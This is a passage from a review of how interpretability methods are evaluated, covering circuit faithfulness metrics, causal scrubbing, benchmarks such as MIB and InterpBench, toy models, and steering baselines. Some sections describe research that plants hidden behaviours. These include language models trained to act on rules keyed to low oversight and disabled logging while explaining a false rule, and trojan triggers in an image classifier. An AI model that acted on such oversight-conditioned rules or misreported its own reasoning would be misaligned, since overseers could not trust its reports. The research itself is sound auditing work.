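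Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 training runs to compare eight methods at five levels of deletion, three times each. That was too many for ImageNet, so the paper used CIFAR-10, which has much smaller images. Few researchers could afford to retrain a large language model even once to test an explanation.

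### Scoring a circuit

To score a circuit, researchers keep the circuit and ablate everything else. The usual formula is

faithfulness = (circuit − ablated) / (full − ablated),

where "full" is the performance of the normal model, "circuit" is its performance with everything outside the circuit ablated, and "ablated" is its performance with everything ablated. A circuit that does no better than the fully ablated model scores 0, and one that matches the normal model scores 1.

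Take the sentence "When Ann and Tom met, Tom gave a book to", and measure performance by the model's score for "Ann" minus its score for "Tom". Suppose this lead is 4 in the normal model. The other numbers depend on what the researcher puts in place of the ablated activations. These are invented:

| Replacement activations | Everything ablated | Circuit kept | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages over many similar sentences | 0.5 | 3.3 | 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.80 |
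| Zeros | 0 | 1 | 1 / 4 = 0.25 |
| Activations from the same sentence with the names swapped | −4 | 0 | 4 / 8 = 0.50 |

The circuit is the same in every row. Replacing activations with their averages preserves what the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, while replacing them with zeros removes that too. Activations from the swapped sentence push the model towards "Tom", so a circuit can score 0.5 just by making the two names equally likely.

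*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that real scores vary just as much. It lists six choices a researcher has to make, including the replacement values, whether to ablate whole components or the connections between them, and whether to do so at every word or only some. No two of the seven earlier papers it compared had made the same choices.

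Wang et al. reported that their GPT-2 circuit recovered 87 per cent of the model's preference for the right name. With other reasonable choices of method, Miller and colleagues got scores above 100 per cent and below zero. Wang et al. specified their circuit as a set of connections at particular words, but tested it by ablating whole components. Miller and colleagues also ablated connections at those words, which fits the hypothesis best. The median score in that test was well over 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

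The score even depends on whether the researcher averages before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's lead is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100 per cent. But if the researcher calculates a percentage for each sentence first, they get 75 and 200, which average 137.5. Miller and colleagues found that this second method gave the GPT-2 circuit substantially higher scores. The circuit's scores on individual sentences also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent, so a circuit can have a good average score and still fit many of the sentences poorly.

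Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Zeros are appropriate if the researcher wants the circuit to include the mechanism for deciding that a name comes next, and averages are appropriate if the researcher takes that decision for granted. In a tiny model with a known algorithm, they found a connection whose only useful information was the position of each symbol, which is the same for every input. Ablating with zeros destroys this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit, whereas ablating with activations from another input preserves it, so the connection can be left out. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had appeared to make mistakes on this model, but all three recovered the circuit perfectly once the methods and the answer key used the same kind of ablation.

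Later results support this. In *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-2 circuits by patching in activations from altered sentences. Circuits found with the same kind of patching missed a perfect score by 0.03 on average, compared with 0.29 when the same search method patched in average activations instead. They had expected this, because a search that uses the same patching resembles the test. Lan and colleagues warn that switching from a model's raw scores to its probabilities can also change which components rank as important. A reviewer therefore can't compare two papers' scores without knowing that both used the same procedure.

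### Necessity and minimality

A high score shows that a circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, but the whole network is sufficient too. Researchers therefore add a minimality condition, which Lan and colleagues write in roughly this form:

for every component k in circuit C, distance(model, C without k) > distance(model, C).

The distance is the difference in behaviour between the model and the circuit, so removing any component must increase it. Necessity is a separate condition, which requires the behaviour to disappear when the researcher ablates the circuit and leaves the rest of the model running.

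In the earlier example, where either of two components, A and B, can turn the output on, no circuit can meet all three conditions.

| Circuit | Sufficient | Minimal | Necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | Yes | Yes | No, because B still works |
| B alone | Yes | Yes | No, because A still works |
| A and B | Yes | No, because either is enough | Yes |

Backup components like these are one reason researchers seldom find a circuit that is small, necessary and sufficient. A paper that reports only sufficiency and minimality could present A as the whole mechanism and miss B.

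### Causal scrubbing

A circuit score tests which components matter, but not what each one does. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) proposes a way to test both. The researcher writes down a hypothesis about which part of the network computes which intermediate result, then swaps activations between inputs in every way that should make no difference if the hypothesis is true.

Suppose the hypothesis is that one neuron detects whether a photograph contains a dog, and that nothing else affects how well the network recognises dogs. The researcher runs the network on a photograph of a dog on a lawn, but gives the neuron its activation from another dog photograph, such as one of a dog on a sofa. Everything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant gets its activation from a random photograph. If the neuron responds only to dogs on grass, the activation from the sofa photograph will lower the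 dog score. For a photograph of a car, the neuron's replacement activation must come from another photograph without a dog. If that photograph shows a cat and the neuron also responds to cats, the dog score will wrongly rise. The test can therefore expose both mistakes that the nine photographs could hide.

Redwood Research prefers random swaps to zeros or averages because calling a component "irrelevant" here means that it carries no useful information about this particular input. The network might still break if the component were turned off.

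The team tried the method on induction heads in a small language model. Their first hypothesis, close to the usual account of these heads, recovered only 35 per cent of the model's performance. They raised this to 86 per cent by adding pathways, for example by letting the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one. They also studied a model that checks whether brackets balance. Two partial hypotheses recovered 88 and 84 per cent, but the hypothesis combining them recovered 72 per cent. More detailed hypotheses allow more swaps, giving them more chances to fail, so a vague explanation can score higher than a precise one.

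Causal scrubbing can still pass a false hypothesis. Like the user studies, it cannot distinguish a dog detector from a grass detector if dogs and grass always appear together in the data. A hypothesis can also score too well by leaving out components that make the right answer less likely.

It's also hard to say how good 86 per cent is. The hypothesis might lack only minor details or something essential. A few months after publication, one member of the team wrote of such percentages, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." In a later review, an author said that the results had led the team to give up interpretability research, and suggested that few others had adopted the method partly because it makes researchers' explanations look bad. Unflattering results are a poor reason to avoid a test, but a reviewer who demanded causal scrubbing would still have no agreed pass mark.

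### Many perfect explanations of one network

Even a perfect score may not identify the mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and 85 circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly. They found an average of about 536 consistent ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, or more than 45,000 in total.

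Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for it in the network. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is on, but not both. Another is to check whether the first is on and the second off, or the reverse. The team tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm. All of these matches had passed intervention tests, so intervening on the network does not necessarily settle which algorithm it uses.

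Many of these explanations must overlap heavily, and a network with six hidden neurons is very different from a language model. But the problem grew with network size, at least at this small scale. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, though not to one. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, which were only three neurons wide.

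Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter causal tests that would account for the whole network and justify whatever the explanation excludes. They also consider accepting several explanations, as physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the purpose. Any of the 85 circuits is good enough to predict the network's output on normal inputs. But if an engineer disables one circuit to remove a behaviour, another may still produce it. A perfect score lets researchers claim they have found a circuit, but they can't claim it is the only one unless they have looked for others.

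### When the map does the work

Searching a network for an algorithm requires a map between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. Causal abstraction is the theory of when such a map is good enough to say that the network implements the algorithm. Geiger (2025) uses it to describe activation patching, causal scrubbing, circuit analysis, SAEs and steering in the same terms.

Mueller and colleagues give an example with addition. To compute 17 + 25, a person adds 7 and 5 and carries a one. In 30 + 47, the carry is zero. If that zero replaces the one in the first sum, the algorithm gives 32 instead of 42. The researcher makes the same swap in the network by replacing the activations that supposedly represent the carry in the first sum with those from the second, then checks whether the network also outputs 32. The faithfulness score is the share of such swaps in which the network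 and the algorithm agree.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that this test becomes trivial if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can then be mapped to any algorithm. Intuitively, a complicated map can do the computation itself. If the activations contain the digits 7 and 5, the map can work out the carry from them, even if the network never does.

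Most papers respond by allowing only linear maps, which treat each variable as a direction, or a few directions, in the activations. Distributed alignment search (DAS), for instance, learns to rotate the activations so that certain coordinates line up with the variable. A linear map can compute much less than an unrestricted one, so a good score means more. But the restriction relies on the hypothesis that networks store features linearly, which the score does not test. If a network stores a variable in some other way, a linear map may miss it. Sutter and colleagues argue that without the restriction, researchers have no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity.

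### What the benchmark ranks

MIB ranks methods for finding circuits and variables rather than ranking individual explanations. Mueller and colleagues fixed the tasks, the models and the altered inputs, and kept some test data private. The tasks include completing sentences like the one about Ann and Tom, arithmetic, and multiple-choice questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

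In the circuit track, each method has to produce circuits of many sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's connections upwards, so researchers can't report only the size that scores best. MIB then calculates the average faithfulness score across sizes, where higher is better, and the average distance from 1, where lower is better. These measures can rate the same method differently. A method whose circuits all score 1.5 does very well on the first measure, because it has left out components that work against the right answer, but it misses by 0.5 on the second because those components are part of how the model behaves.

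The best method overall was a version of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection instead of running every patch. More surprisingly, exact patching did not always perform best. On the name task, its circuits were 0.02 away from a perfect score in GPT-2 but 0.49 away in another small model, Qwen 2.5. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow. Exact patching also tests connections one at a time, which may not predict what happens when many are ablated together.

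The 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight circuit methods. One team combined the scores of several existing methods and did best on average faithfulness. Another discarded connections whose effect changed sign from one sample of data to the next and did best on distance from 1. No entry was the clear winner, and many covered only some of the models and tasks.

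The other track tests methods for finding variables. In one task, the model answers questions about cities, and the method must locate the part of the activations that represents a city's continent, country or language. The table gives the percentage of swaps in Llama 3.1 that had the predicted effect, averaged over layers. The last two rows are from the competition.

| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
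|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons | 68 | 53 | 58 |
| Selected SAE features | 64 | 50 | 55 |
| DAS | 75 | 58 | 63 |
| DAS with a simple non-linear step | 84 | 70 | 72 |
| DAS with a more flexible non-linear step | 83 | 70 | 72 |

SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons on this task or most others. This result counts against using SAEs to find variables that researchers have already specified, but it is only weak evidence about their value for discovering unexpected ones. DAS had an advantage because it learns its directions from the algorithm's answers.

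Low scores are harder to interpret. No method found a convincing carry variable for addition. Results were at chance in one model and only slightly encouraging in Llama. The methods may have failed, or the models may not add by carrying. Mueller and colleagues leave both possibilities open because the benchmark specifies which algorithm to look for, and nobody knows whether the models use it.

The non-linear entries improved on DAS by 8 to 12 points in the city task, but they also bring back the problem that Sutter and colleagues described. The simpler version did about as well as the more flexible one, so extra flexibility alone does not seem to explain the gain. Arad and colleagues still ask for more controls to show that the variables are in the model and were not learned by the map. One such control would be a randomisation check, which trains the same map on a model with random weights.

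## What is learned from models whose mechanism is known?

Some researchers avoid the ambiguity of results like those on MIB's addition task by building or training a network whose mechanism they know. They then apply an interpretability method to the network and check whether it recovers that mechanism. Most of these networks are toy models, which are small and simple enough to analyse completely.

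### Compiling programs into networks

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer, without any training. One of the programs computes, at each position in a string of letters, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, one layer writes a 1 wherever the letter is "x" and a 0 elsewhere. An attention layer, which moves information between positions, then averages these numbers over the current and earlier positions.

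Tracr gives every variable in the program its own labeled dimensions in the network's activations. A researcher who trains a probe to detect "x" therefore knows which dimensions hold it and which later step uses it.

Compiled networks look very little like trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of the weights and activations in compiled networks are zero. Each variable also has its own dimensions, so a person can often understand a compiled network just by looking at its activations. This separation could also let an interpretability method score well.

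Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by training them to fit their activations into fewer dimensions. The letter-counting network worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with the original 14. A network that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but the average similarity between its activations and the original's was about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The original network marked each number's target position with a 1 in a row of zeros, while the compressed one seemed to store the position as a single quantity. Although training could change only one matrix, the compiler's labels no longer described the network exactly.

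### Training a network to contain a circuit

Gupta and colleagues instead trained networks to contain a chosen circuit. They assigned each step of the circuit to a component of the network. They then took two inputs, replaced a step's value in the circuit on one input with its value on the other, and made the same swap in the assigned component. They trained the network to match the circuit's output after each swap.

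An earlier version of this training ignored the unassigned components, so a network could pass every swap even if one of those components contributed to the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap activations in the unassigned components and penalise any change in the output. They trained their 16 main networks until each passed every swap of both kinds on validation data. Of the 86 networks in the full InterpBench collection, 85 contain circuits from Tracr programs and one contains a simplified version of the GPT-2 circuit that Wang et al. described.

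This guarantee depends on the type of intervention. Replacing the unassigned components' activations with averages did not change the output, but replacing them with zeros did. An unassigned component may supply a constant that the rest of the network relies on, and swapping activations between inputs would not reveal it. Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may not be entirely true, but add that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

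The weights resemble those of an ordinary trained network much more than Tracr's do. ACDC, a circuit-finding method that tests connections by intervening on them, also behaved more as it does on ordinary networks. But each network is tiny and performs only one task.

Known circuits helped researchers tell apart methods that had looked similar in earlier tests. Researchers had previously compared ACDC with subnetwork probing, mostly on circuits worked out by hand, and found no clear difference. On InterpBench, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004). Plain attribution patching did poorly, but a version that averages gradients over several steps did about as well as ACDC.

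### Board games as an answer key

InterpBench's networks have too few features for a useful test of SAEs. Models trained on board games have many more, and researchers can list the ones they expect to find. OthelloGPT, for example, is a transformer that learned to predict legal Othello moves from 20 million randomly played games. Its input consists only of lists of moves, yet researchers can use linear probes to read the contents of each board square from its activations.

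Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained SAEs on OthelloGPT and a similar chess model. They scored the SAEs in two ways, both based on F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

To measure coverage, they took each fact about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", found the feature that best detects it, and averaged the F1 scores. To measure reconstruction, they used 1,000 games to find features that were at least 95 per cent precise for some fact. In another 1,000 games, they predicted a fact whenever any of its features was active, and compared the resulting board with the real one.

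| Score | SAE on a model with random weights | SAE on the trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Reconstruction, chess | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Reconstruction, Othello | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

These measures clearly distinguish trained models from random ones, unlike the automated scores that Heap and colleagues examined. The measures also showed that larger dictionaries were better, which the usual proxy metrics had not shown.

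The SAEs did much better on reconstruction than on coverage because their features often represent combinations of squares. Suppose a feature is active only when there are black discs on both d3 and d4. Whenever it is active, d3 holds a black disc, but if it is active in only 30 per cent of the positions with a black disc on d3, its F1 for that square is 0.46. Several such features together can still recover the whole board. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* reports that an earlier study looked for single features that detected one state of one square with high precision and recall, and found them for only 33 of 192 states. The two studies used different SAEs, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole difference. But a reader of the earlier study could easily have concluded that SAEs miss most of what OthelloGPT represents.

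The Othello board is ground truth about the game, but a model need not represent it square by square and may not use it consistently. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites an experiment by Vafa and colleagues on a version of OthelloGPT trained on championship games. The model could predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. It also produced mostly invalid games when the researchers replaced even a small share of the moves with other legal ones. Cao and colleagues conclude that a probe can read the board almost perfectly from a model that is probably memorising sequences.

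They therefore tested whether activations reveal illegal moves, which anyone who knows the rules can identify. Their detector ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68 per cent of the time using ordinary activations, and 75 per cent using the best of eight types of SAE.

Even when they can check results against the board, researchers disagree about whether probes or SAEs are better. Karvonen and colleagues treat the probes' higher scores as a sign that SAEs miss information. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) favors SAEs, arguing that probes mainly detect whatever is useful for classification.

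### Pando: predicting a model that follows a known rule

A method can recover something true about a model but reveal no more than people could learn by asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested for this using 720 language models with planted behaviours. They trained each model to answer yes or no according to a decision tree, a rule that checks up to four of ten facts in the input. For example, a model might answer yes only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

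A third of the models learned only to give the answer. Another third also learned to explain their real rule, and the rest learned to explain a false one based on entirely different facts. Zhong and colleagues then gave a language model ten inputs with the trained model's answers, along with the output of one tool or none, and asked it to work out the rule. Another language model used this rule to predict the trained model's answers to 90 new inputs. The table shows the percentage it predicted correctly.

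| Extra information | No explanation trained | True explanation trained | False explanation trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model could explain itself truthfully, asking it worked best. Otherwise the best tool was relevance patching, a gradient-based method that added about four or five points. SAE features and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Each figure has a margin of error of roughly two points, so the smaller differences mean little.

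Gradients worked better because they tracked how the model used each fact. Whether a fact was in the rule explained more than half of the variation in relevance-patching scores, but only 2 per cent of the variation in scores from the logit lens, a method that reads a model's intermediate activations as if they were its final output. The logit-lens scores depended mostly on which fact was being scored, so the method would tend to highlight the same facts whatever the rule.

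Relevance patching helped more with identifying the right facts than with predicting answers. In models without trained explanations, it raised the F1 score for naming those facts from 61.6 to 78.4 per cent. Predicting answers also requires the exact thresholds, which ten examples seldom reveal. For rules that used four facts, every method scored about 57 to 61 per cent, while always guessing a model's more common answer would have scored about 50 to 60 per cent.

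Zhong and colleagues also tested a simple program that used only the ten examples and the fact that the rule was a decision tree. It scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 per cent in the three conditions, about the same as gradients. In this test, knowing the form of the rule helped about as much as access to the model's internals, but an auditor of a real model would not know the rule's form.

### Two accounts of the same small network

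Researchers who train a toy model in the ordinary way know the task, but they still have to discover how the model performs it. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) and *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied the same kind of network on the same task and described different algorithms.

In the main version of the task, the network receives two shuffles of five objects, such as playing cards. It must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. The 120 possible shuffles, together with this rule for combining them, form what mathematicians call a group.

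Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the network converts each shuffle into a matrix and multiplies the two matrices. It then scores each possible answer c by

score(c) = trace(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹),

where a and b are the two shuffles, ρ(a) is the matrix for a, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The correct answer gets the highest score because the three matrices then multiply to the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

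Two families of matrices explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the network's outputs and almost all of the variance in how it encoded the shuffles. Removing the main family's product from the activations raised the network's error from almost nothing to worse than random guessing. Replacing the relevant neurons' activations with the exact matrix entries reduced the error by 70 per cent.

Stander and colleagues looked at individual neurons before the step that sets negative values to zero, and noticed that each neuron's inputs took only a few distinct values. They concluded that the neurons sort shuffles into sets called cosets, such as all the shuffles that put a particular card in a particular place.

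Suppose the first shuffle moves the ace to place p, and the second moves whatever is in place q to the top. The ace ends up on top only if p and q are the same. One kind of neuron checks this by adding two numbers:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number for q | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Number for p | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If p and q are both 2, the numbers cancel and the neuron does not activate. If q is 2 and p is 4, the total is 4 and the neuron activates. If q is 4 and p is 2, the total is −4, which the network sets to zero, so it needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect this case. With 25 such checks, one for each card and place, the network can identify the shuffle.

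These accounts overlap more than they seem to. A five-by-five matrix can represent a shuffle, with a 1 wherever a card goes to a place, so its entries are the answers to the 25 checks. The main family of matrices that Chughtai and colleagues found consists of these matrices with one redundant dimension removed. A network that only checked cards and places would therefore also appear to encode that family, and would also fail if it were removed. The evidence from encodings and ablations fitted the matrix account but could not rule out the coset account.

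ICML accepted the paper by Chughtai and colleagues in 2023 and the one by Stander and colleagues in 2024. The first paper's reviewers had no rival account to compare it with, and its ablations were the kind of causal evidence that reviewers often ask for. The second paper's reviewers could see that the two accounts conflicted, because its abstract mentions the conflict. But they only had to decide whether to accept that paper, and accepting it did not reopen the earlier decision. Stander and colleagues wrote that working out why the accounts differed took "extensive effort", probably far more than a reviewer could spare.

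In 2025 a group led by Wu (not the Wu who replied to Makelov and colleagues) reconciled the two accounts. According to Lan and colleagues, the group showed that both were partly correct but could not be compared directly because their experimental methods differed.

### Do results on toy models carry over?

Researchers who build these tests usually argue that a method's failure is more informative than its success. Lindner and colleagues call success on compiled models a minimum bar, because a method might exploit the models' unusual neatness. Gupta and colleagues reason that a method that cannot find the right circuit in a tiny network will not give faithful results on a large one. Zhong and colleagues treat the failures on Pando as a lower bound on how hard real auditing is.

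This argument assumes that the toy model is easier than the real one in every way that matters to the method, which is not always true. Gupta and colleagues investigated why attribution patching, which relies on gradients, did poorly on their networks. They found that the networks had very small gradients, possibly because the networks had been trained to pass every swap. The method may therefore have failed because of how they made the networks. A version of attribution patching came first on MIB, which uses ordinary language models.

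The SAEs may have failed on Pando for a similar reason. Zhong and colleagues took them from a public collection made before the models learned their rules, so the SAEs may have lacked features for those rules. The result still matters to anyone who plans to use ready-made SAEs on a modified model, but it is weaker evidence against SAEs trained on the model under study. Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent run 78 experiments to improve on the tools. The agent tried SAE features among many other things and found only small gains over relevance patching, so poor use of the SAEs' output is probably not the main reason they failed.

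A method can also fail because of the answer key, as Miller and colleagues found when the methods and the key used different kinds of ablation. Failure on a toy model is therefore strong evidence against a method only once researchers have ruled out faults in the model and the scoring.

Success on small networks can carry over to large ones if both solve similar problems in similar ways, an idea that Chughtai and colleagues call universality. They found mixed evidence for it. All their networks seemed to use the same general algorithm, but networks that differed only in their random starting weights often used different families of matrices. The claim that the networks share an algorithm also depends on the account that Stander and colleagues disputed.

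A toy model can also be valuable even when it isn't used to test a method. The best-known example is *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Elhage and colleagues published in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2022. They trained very small networks on artificial data with known features and showed that a network can store more features than it has dimensions, which they called superposition.

For example, a network can represent three features in two dimensions by pointing them 120 degrees apart. When only one feature is active, it reads as 1 and the others as −0.5, which the network can set to zero. When two are active, each reads as only 0.5. The arrangement therefore works well if features are rarely active together.

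Work on toy networks gave researchers a possible explanation for why single neurons respond to unrelated concepts, and a reason to look for features as directions in activation space instead of as single neurons. Gupta and colleagues credit the idea with inspiring sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The toy networks did not provide a benchmark or a ranking of methods, and they could not show that large language models store features the same way.

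Lindner and colleagues later found the same pattern in their compressed letter-counting network. It mostly kept separate dimensions for the variables it needed, discarded the letters it did not need, and let the position labels overlap. This extends the result to a network that runs a multi-step algorithm, though still a toy one. Gupta and colleagues note that some features in language models seem to be circular, which does not fit the picture of one direction per feature.

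## Should usefulness on a task be the test?

Some researchers would judge an explanation by whether it helps someone do a job better than the best alternative would. The 2024 mechanistic workshop invited this kind of "fair fight", and these researchers would require it. If engineers can fix the classifier just as well by adding photographs to its training data, the explanation of the dog neuron fails this test, even if it is true.

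Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) argue for usefulness as the test from an engineer's point of view in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They say people want interpretability tools largely to learn how a model will behave on inputs unlike those in a test set, yet the tools have found few previously unknown bugs.

Orgad and colleagues propose a broader standard, actionability. Research is actionable if it leads people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, for some purpose outside interpretability. How actionable it is depends on its concreteness, which is how precisely it describes the action, and its validation, which is how well it shows that the action works. "Knowing about dog neurons could make classifiers safer" is neither concrete nor validated. "Ablate this neuron when the photograph contains snow" is concrete, and someone could validate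 it by trying it and measuring the errors.

Under their checklist, authors should name a problem and an audience, propose an action, try it themselves, and use realistic models and data. The result should beat ordinary methods such as prompting and fine-tuning, hold for other models, and leave the model's other abilities intact. Orgad and colleagues complain that researchers often grade "on a curve" by comparing interpretability methods only with each other. They also think venues give authors little reason to do more, because reviewers accept papers for new methods alone and may dismiss applications as "merely engineering".

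### Finding planted triggers

Casper and colleagues trained twelve faults, known as trojans, into an image classifier. Each had a trigger that caused a particular mistake. Four triggers were small pictures pasted into the photograph, such as a smiley face that made the network label the image "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as the texture of elephant skin, and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made it label the image "cicada".

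A saliency map can reveal a trigger only if the user already has a photograph containing it. The researchers gave 16 saliency methods photographs with a trigger picture pasted in, and most struggled to mark that picture better than an edge detector did.

The main experiment tested nine methods that construct images to provoke a chosen answer. For each method, 100 people looked at the images and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would have been right 12.5 per cent of the time. No method reached 50 per cent on average, and none was generally successful for the style triggers. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together and did slightly better than any single group, but the difference was not significant.

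Finding a real fault would be harder than finding these planted triggers, because the methods started from the wrong answer, such as "cicada", and the participants only had to recognise the trigger in a list. Casper and colleagues add that networks learn planted triggers unusually strongly. But they do not treat failure as strong evidence that a tool is worthless, because the benchmark covers only twelve triggers and one kind of question.

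### Steering against prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with the methods developers already use. The task was to make a language model work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to unrelated instructions. The tests covered two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer taken from the labels of SAE features.

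Another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a zero on any rating makes the score zero. Fluent text about the bridge therefore scores zero if it doesn't follow the instruction. The benchmark also tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

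| Method | How it works | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks in words | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Trains a small addition to the weights | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for both tasks from labelled examples | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.239 | 0.942 |
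| SAE, by label | Uses the feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, by examples | Uses the feature that best separates labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Probe | Learns a direction that predicts the concept | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting was the best method for steering. The probe was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering, so success on one task does not reliably predict success on another. Much of the SAEs' trouble with detection came from their automatically written labels. Choosing features with labelled examples instead raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but did not improve steering. A classifier that only counted words in the text, without using the model, scored 0.914 for detection, so that task was probably too easy to be a good test of how well anyone understands the model.

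Arad and others argued in 2025 that SAEs steer well once researchers choose the right features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) give this some support in *Steering LLMs?*. They matched SAE features to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, discarded features that scored poorly on Arad's measure of effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. Steering with these features scored close to LoRA on AxBench's scale but below prompting.

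This shows that some SAE features steer well. It is a weaker answer for someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept, because that concept may not be among the 50. The selection also relies on labelled data, and one attraction of SAEs was that they didn't need labels.

Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that prompting can seem an unfair comparison, because developers train these models to follow instructions. That advantage matters if the experiment is supposed to show whether the SAE has found the model's own representation of the bridge, but not to an engineer who only wants the model to mention the bridge.

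Even the distinction between an interpretability method and a baseline is unclear. A version of representation fine-tuning, which trains changes to a model's activations, came second in AxBench with a score of 0.741. Wu and colleagues listed it as a baseline that steering methods had not beaten, while Orgad and colleagues cite representation fine-tuning as a practical success inspired by interpretability.

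### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a similar comparison in a 2025 post. They wanted to detect requests for harmful help, including those disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources and with different jailbreaks.

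The ordinary linear probe ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about 99.9 per cent of the time, even on the unfamiliar set. Probes using a single SAE feature did worse. Those using five or more were almost perfect on familiar prompts but lost more accuracy than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones. The team had expected SAEs to help with unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary probe can use every direction in the activations, including accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, and they thought a probe restricted to a few SAE features would have to rely on the concepts that mattered.

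SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the data. Only the harmless prompts included questions, and one of the features that best separated the two groups seemed to respond to question marks. The team corrected such differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the ordinary probe too. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a study of SAE probes, found that simple methods without SAEs could identify misleading correlations about as well. It also found that adding SAEs to a collection of other probes gave no consistent improvement.

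Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that the harmful-request experiment does not show that SAEs represent concepts badly, because even an SAE that split the activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce a better detector. In Marks's view, a probe used only as a classifier isn't really interpretability, and an SAE losing to one mostly suggests that the task did not need interpretability.

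Smith and colleagues conceded that they were no longer sure even an ideal SAE should win. They gave more weight to the fact that several groups had tried SAEs on different tasks and few had found a convincing case where SAEs beat simple alternatives. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the groups having chosen tasks where SAEs had a real chance.

### Do proxy metrics predict usefulness?

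Researchers usually improve SAEs by making them reconstruct a model's activations more accurately with the same number of active features. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes SAEs better in other ways by scoring over 200 of them on eight metrics. Some metrics resembled practical tasks, such as making a model forget dangerous biology, while others were diagnostic, such as whether a single feature can identify a person's profession.

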